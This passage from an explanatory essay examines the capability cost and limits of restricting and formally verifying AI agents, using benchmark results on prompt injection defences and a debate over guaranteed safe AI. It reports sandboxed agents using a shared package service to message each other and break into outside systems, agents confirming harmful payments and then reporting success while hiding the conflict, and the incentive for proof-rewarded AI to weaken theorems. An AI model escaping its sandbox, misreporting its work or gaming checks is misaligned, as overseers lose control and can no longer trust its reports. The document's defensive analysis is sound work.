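In each of the last two groups, 38.5% of the attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded, and none succeeded against the other two agents. SA-CUA completed more of the tasks with false values than the unprotected agent did, because an agent that accepts the false value usually fails the task. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the provider stored and reused the repeated parts of the prompt.

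Some tasks remain impossible for SA-CUA. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, and the seller's description is the only evidence that it does, the agent has nothing to check the description against. It can't complete the purchase unless the user confirms it or gives up the guarantee.

### Tasks on which a restriction helps

A restriction can also improve an agent's work. FORGE enforced an airline's own rules on agents that handled simulated customer requests, for example by blocking the cancellation of a booking that was not eligible. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the share of tasks that an agent got right in all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. When FORGE blocked a call, it gave the reason, so the agent could correct its mistake before doing any damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did slightly worse, and in a similar test with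 a retailer's rules, average success rose by only about one point. The checks increased the typical running time by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA's bibliography agent on 100 topics, with Sonnet 5 as the model. They counted a citation as invented if its authors, year or identifier were wrong. ELBA's agent invented none of its 925 citations, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool invented 19 of 1,002. The ordinary agent also used about four times as many model calls, 2.5 times as many output tokens and 65 times as many input tokens. Part of ELBA's advantage probably comes from its direct access to the DBLP database, since an ordinary agent with a tool that copied entries straight from DBLP might also have avoided invented citations.

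Hiding untrusted text can also help an agent complete more tasks when that text contains an attacker's instructions. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on websites where attackers had planted instructions. With o4-mini on a copy of Reddit, Prudentia, whose planner never saw the instructions, completed 63.9% of tasks. The ordinary agent completed 36.1%, often because the instructions confused it.

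The airline's rules and the requirement to copy citations from a database exclude few useful actions, because they describe what the agent should have been doing anyway. But a general rule against acting on untrusted text excludes a lot of legitimate work, including most of the invoice assistant's job.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tasks are short. A check that wrongly blocks a small share of steps does little harm in a short task but could make a long one fail. If a check blocked 2% of necessary steps and the agent could never find another way, the agent would finish about 90% of five-step tasks (0.98^5) but only about 13% of hundred-step tasks (0.98^100). Real agents can often try something else, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but the benchmarks don't show by how much.

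They also provide little evidence about coding agents, which are among the most widely used agents. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a coding assistant, with a rule that it must run a security scan before it publishes code. Enforcing that one narrow rule doesn't show how much of a large programming project an agent could complete in a language like ELBA's.

Nobody had adjusted most of the policies in these tests to a particular workplace. Costa and colleagues, for example, treated the text of every email as untrusted because some of the benchmark's attacks used emails. A real office could trust verified messages from its own staff, which would reduce the loss of capability. It would also have to guard against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, which could increase the loss.

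Adjusting a policy takes labour, the least measured burden of the restrictions. Foerster and colleagues say making their design useful took as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents. Their first version, which lacked detailed guidance for the planner, solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts, and the final version solved 35.

### Do better models shrink the tax?

Better models have reduced the capability lost to the architecture. Even with a person approving every request, FIDES lowered GPT-4o's task completion on AgentDojo from 72.2% to 56.3%. Under the same conditions, it raised GPT-5's from 72.3% to 78.9%. Foerster and colleagues also found that success depended mainly on the quality of the planning model.

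A better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. In the ELBA experiment, the four models completed between 14 and 18 of the 21 tasks without the policies, and between 8 and 10 with them. A stronger planner may find a permitted route that a weaker one missed, as Prudentia did. If no permitted route exists, someone has to change the policy or approve an exception.

As models improve, the restrictions could sacrifice less capability but also provide less benefit, because the same policy prevents fewer attacks if ordinary models become harder to deceive. The benefit might not shrink if attackers improve as quickly or agents get access to things that are more valuable to steal.

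### Who has a reason to pay

An office that now requires a person to approve every payment has the clearest reason to use a restricted agent, which saves labour if only a few payments still need approval. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about seven approvals in total for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while the ordinary agent needed 52 for those it completed. People who see fewer requests may also read them more carefully. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead users to approve actions without thinking.

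A business is in a different position if its competitors don't restrict their agents. If the agents at two bookkeeping firms completed requests at ELBA's average rates, the firm with the policies would have to handle 56 of every 100 requests by hand, and the firm without them 24. The second firm could charge less, and in most months its clients would notice no difference, because successful attacks are rare. If clients bear the losses from fraud, the first firm pays for a benefit it doesn't receive. It may still keep the policies if clients ask for evidence of safety, if an insurer offers a lower premium, or if it would have to compensate clients for their losses. A law requiring both firms to adopt the policies would remove the disadvantage.

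A firm can also lose less capability by restricting only the work that could do serious damage. For example, one agent could make payments through a strict gate, while another could use a general interpreter to sort out credit notes but have no access to the bank. This helps a company less if it sells a general-purpose agent, because it doesn't know in advance which of its customers' tasks are dangerous. If it restricts all of them, its product will do worse in comparisons that count only completed tasks. If it leaves the restrictions to its customers, each of them has to decide whether to accept the loss of capability.

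## What can still go wrong when every check passes?

An office that accepts a restricted agent gets a narrow guarantee in return. Suppose the invoice assistant has spent 900 euros this month when an approved supplier sends an 800-euro invoice for chairs. The policy also requires a recorded delivery, and the warehouse system shows one even though the chairs never arrived. The new total would be 1,700 euros, so every check passes and the assistant pays.

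### Four gaps between the check and the world

In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues designed, a proof shows only that the records obey the contract. The office also relies on fidelity (the records describe the world correctly) and adequacy (if the records obey the contract, the world is safe).

In the chairs example, the error is in the model of the world. Perhaps someone at the warehouse scanned the delivery note before the lorry was unloaded, and the driver left with the chairs. If the record means "the chairs are in the building", fidelity fails. The office could instead define the record to mean "someone scanned a delivery note", which is true, but then adequacy fails because a scanned note doesn't guarantee that the chairs are in the building.

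A model of a tool can be wrong too. Suppose the assistant searches the bank's records for an earlier payment of the same invoice, and the search times out. If the model treats a timeout as "no earlier payment", the assistant can prove that paying is safe, and the office may pay twice.

The specification may also be wrong. With a cap of 2,000 euros per calendar month, the assistant can pay 2,000 euros on 31 October and another 2,000 on 1 November. Both payments comply with the policy, but together they defeat its purpose if the office wanted to limit its losses from a sudden fraud. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

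Some harm comes from content that no formal rule captures. An office without a warehouse system might rely on a supplier's email saying that the caretaker accepted the chairs this morning. A gate can check who sent the email, but not whether it is true. It also can't check whether what the assistant writes is true, so if the assistant wrongly tells a colleague that the chairs have arrived, the colleague may approve the next order.

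Finally, the agent may affect the world through a route that the check doesn't cover. The assistant could email a colleague who has access to the bank and ask them to make a payment by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. The agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages and send requests to the internet, and went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that if the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even if every tool call comes with a proof.

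### From intentions to policies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal policy translated from ordinary-language instructions should agree with them about every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous. For example, "Pay our regular suppliers first" leaves open which suppliers count as regular. Someone has to define such words before a translation can be correct or incorrect.

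Language models write formally valid policies much more reliably than correct ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90% of the formulas they write in a common logic for the order of events are valid. But it found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning of the formulas wrong less than 10% of the time.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured the same gap for mathematical statements translated into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's translations, but only 57.7% of all its translations also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of the 29.5-point difference to translation errors. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages helped, but nearly half of the additional translations Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. Newer models seem to do better. A model rejected 54 translations by two of them, but a review attributed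 only four of those rejections to translation errors. These results may not carry over to office rules, which are usually much more ambiguous than mathematical statements.

A wrong translation can make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to translate the faulty step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is never true and anything follows from it, including the false value of 51.

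Similarly, Palumbo and colleagues warn that a policy rule based on a wrong assumption about the data may never match anything, without producing an error message. If the office's rule is meant to block invoices marked "disputed" but its software marks them "in dispute", the rule won't block them.

Palumbo and colleagues look for such mistakes by having a model describe each formal rule in plain language without seeing the original text, then comparing the description with that text. They also compare the policy's decisions on recorded runs with those of a model given the original text. They acknowledge that this second test measures agreement with the model's interpretation. If the model interprets "a month" differently from the office, its policy and its verdicts can agree and both be wrong.

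### When a model's verdict counts as true

When a rule is hard to translate, the parties can rely on an appointed expert, as in the family's travel contract, but the guarantee then covers only the verdict the expert recorded, not whether that verdict is correct. If the office appointed a model to judge from photographs whether goods had arrived, a convincing forged photograph would satisfy the rule even if they hadn't.

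Asking again about the same evidence doesn't help a fraudster if the contract reuses the recorded answer, but submitting new evidence might. If the expert wrongly accepts 2% of forged photographs and its errors are independent, a fraudster who submits 50 different forgeries has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.98^50). Ciliberto and colleagues suggest limiting repeated attempts and testing experts on adversarial examples before anyone signs. These measures make the expert harder to fool, but the proof doesn't establish by how much.

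### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Suppose one of the office's agents can edit the supplier list but can't pay anyone, and another can pay anyone on the list but can't edit it. Neither can pay a fraudster on its own, but if the first adds the fraudster's account to the list, the second can pay it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that components that are each safe alone can be unsafe together whenever a forbidden ability requires two others at once. A map that shows only how single abilities lead to others will miss this danger. The paper correctly concludes that checking each component separately cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, but this doesn't rule out checking the whole system.

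Such a check can take a very long time. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when alone but unsafe when they exchange messages. For agents with limited memory, it shows that running the system for long enough determines whether it is safe on a given input. If each of n agents can be in N different states, this can take up to N^n steps. Five agents with only 1,000 states each could need 10^15 steps.

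A policy about a shared quantity avoids this search. Suppose two assistants pay through different banks. The gate can record upper limits, b₁ and b₂, on what each bank may charge and require b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2,000 euros. The total charged then stays within 2,000 euros however the assistants behave, because the policy covers the history of both assistants.

A policy is harder to write when the harm comes from a combination of facts. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that work through a screen on 600 scenarios in which every screen is harmless and only the combination is harmful. In an invoice version, one screen might show that the office has cancelled a contract, and a later one might ask the assistant to confirm a payment for its renewal. The agents recognized the problem when asked about the same screens, but they often went ahead when doing the task themselves. In 81–87% of its harmful runs, DeepSeek-1017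 stated the conflict, confirmed the step anyway, and then reported success without mentioning the conflict. A gate could block the renewal only if somebody had anticipated that cancelled contracts matter and built the gate to keep a record of them.

A policy can also protect the people who agreed to it while harming others. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforceable contracts could help parties coordinate in harmful ways. For example, two shops could use such a contract to fix prices, and every proof would still be correct.

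### Dickson's case against relying on proofs

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such gaps rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Dickson was responding to Tegmark and Omohundro and to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposed proving an AI system safe relative to a model of the world.

Dickson argues mainly that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain internal errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

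Modelling the world well enough is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. We also lack the necessary measurements. Misinformation may not even have a workable definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

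Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it wouldn't transform modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't show that the machine in front of you is the one the proof describes.

Nora Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it can give only an upper limit for a temperature, such as 50 degrees, as long as the limit is correct. Instead of simulating a human body to show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would be sound but incomplete, because it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system. To identify the machine,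 Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

In the comments, Omohundro suggested a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. This resembles the office's supplier list. The proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list, so people would still be responsible for what is on it.

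Ammann conceded that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that it also doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) had already objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model and a specification only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds added that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's concession about chatbots supports this criticism. A guarantee can depend on an assumption that a monitor checks, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in writing that monitoring would be pointless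 if there really were a guarantee.

The disagreement is about whether anyone can find a model that is conservative enough to be true without ruling out everything useful. A maximum fee is enough for a bank payment, but nobody has a comparable limit for the effect of a persuasive message on its reader.

Driving is somewhere in between. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* presents driving as a practical near-term use of such proofs. A reader objected that the formal driving rules it relies on come nowhere near defining safe driving. According to the explanation of one rule, people instinctively drive "extra cautiously" near a school, which is easy to understand but hard to formalize.

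### What cheap proofs changed

By late 2026, AI had written very large proofs about software and helped build models of processors and Python. Dickson's doubts about modelling therefore look too strong for computer systems, because developers can test a model against the real system as often as they like. Those projects provide little evidence about how well viruses or people can be modelled.

The 2026 debate has mostly been about what a finished proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to formalize a software library and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about a model's rewritten version of a program doesn't necessarily apply to the original.

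Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the general method. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules to translate code into a specification, or at least running the specification and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

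Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people must review the definitions and models behind a proof, even though nobody has to review the proof itself. A person can easily confirm a bug report because it concerns one case, but a proof covers all cases, and one wrong definition can undermine it. When proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on choosing meaningful theorems, and other experts examined the results. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" about a thousandfold, far more than such experts can examine. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead say which properties of which system they have proved, and what they had to trust. The bugs in CompCert's unverified parts and in the eBPF verifier show why the trusted parts matter.

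Proofs have become much easier to produce, which has greatly weakened the objection that verification takes too much labour, at least for software. But they don't show that the specification is right. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, explains that this usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world, so a better programming language can't easily solve the problem. It may get worse, because an AI system rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken a theorem it can't prove. Errors in world models, false or persuasive content, and routes the checks don't cover also remain problems.

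### Properties still worth proving

These objections are much weaker against rules about things a computer already controls and records, such as a limit on a total, which the office can set without defining honesty.

| Property | What a proof can establish | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Total charges never exceed the cap | The bank respects the maximum charge, and no payment bypasses the gate |
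| Data flow | Text from the salary files never reaches an outside address | The labels are right, and every outgoing channel is covered, including the one to the model's provider |
| File access | The agent can't read or change files outside one folder | The operating system enforces the boundary, and no shared service offers a way around it |

The cap didn't stop the office from paying for chairs that never came. But even if every supplier on the list were dishonest, the office could lose at most 2,000 euros in a calendar month through the assistant's payments.

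*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out another advantage of such explicit rules. Tightening them can't permit anything the old policy excluded, as long as enforcement works and stays the same. After losing 800 euros, the office could require a person to confirm deliveries worth more than 500. The cap and the supplier list would still hold and wouldn't need to be proved again.
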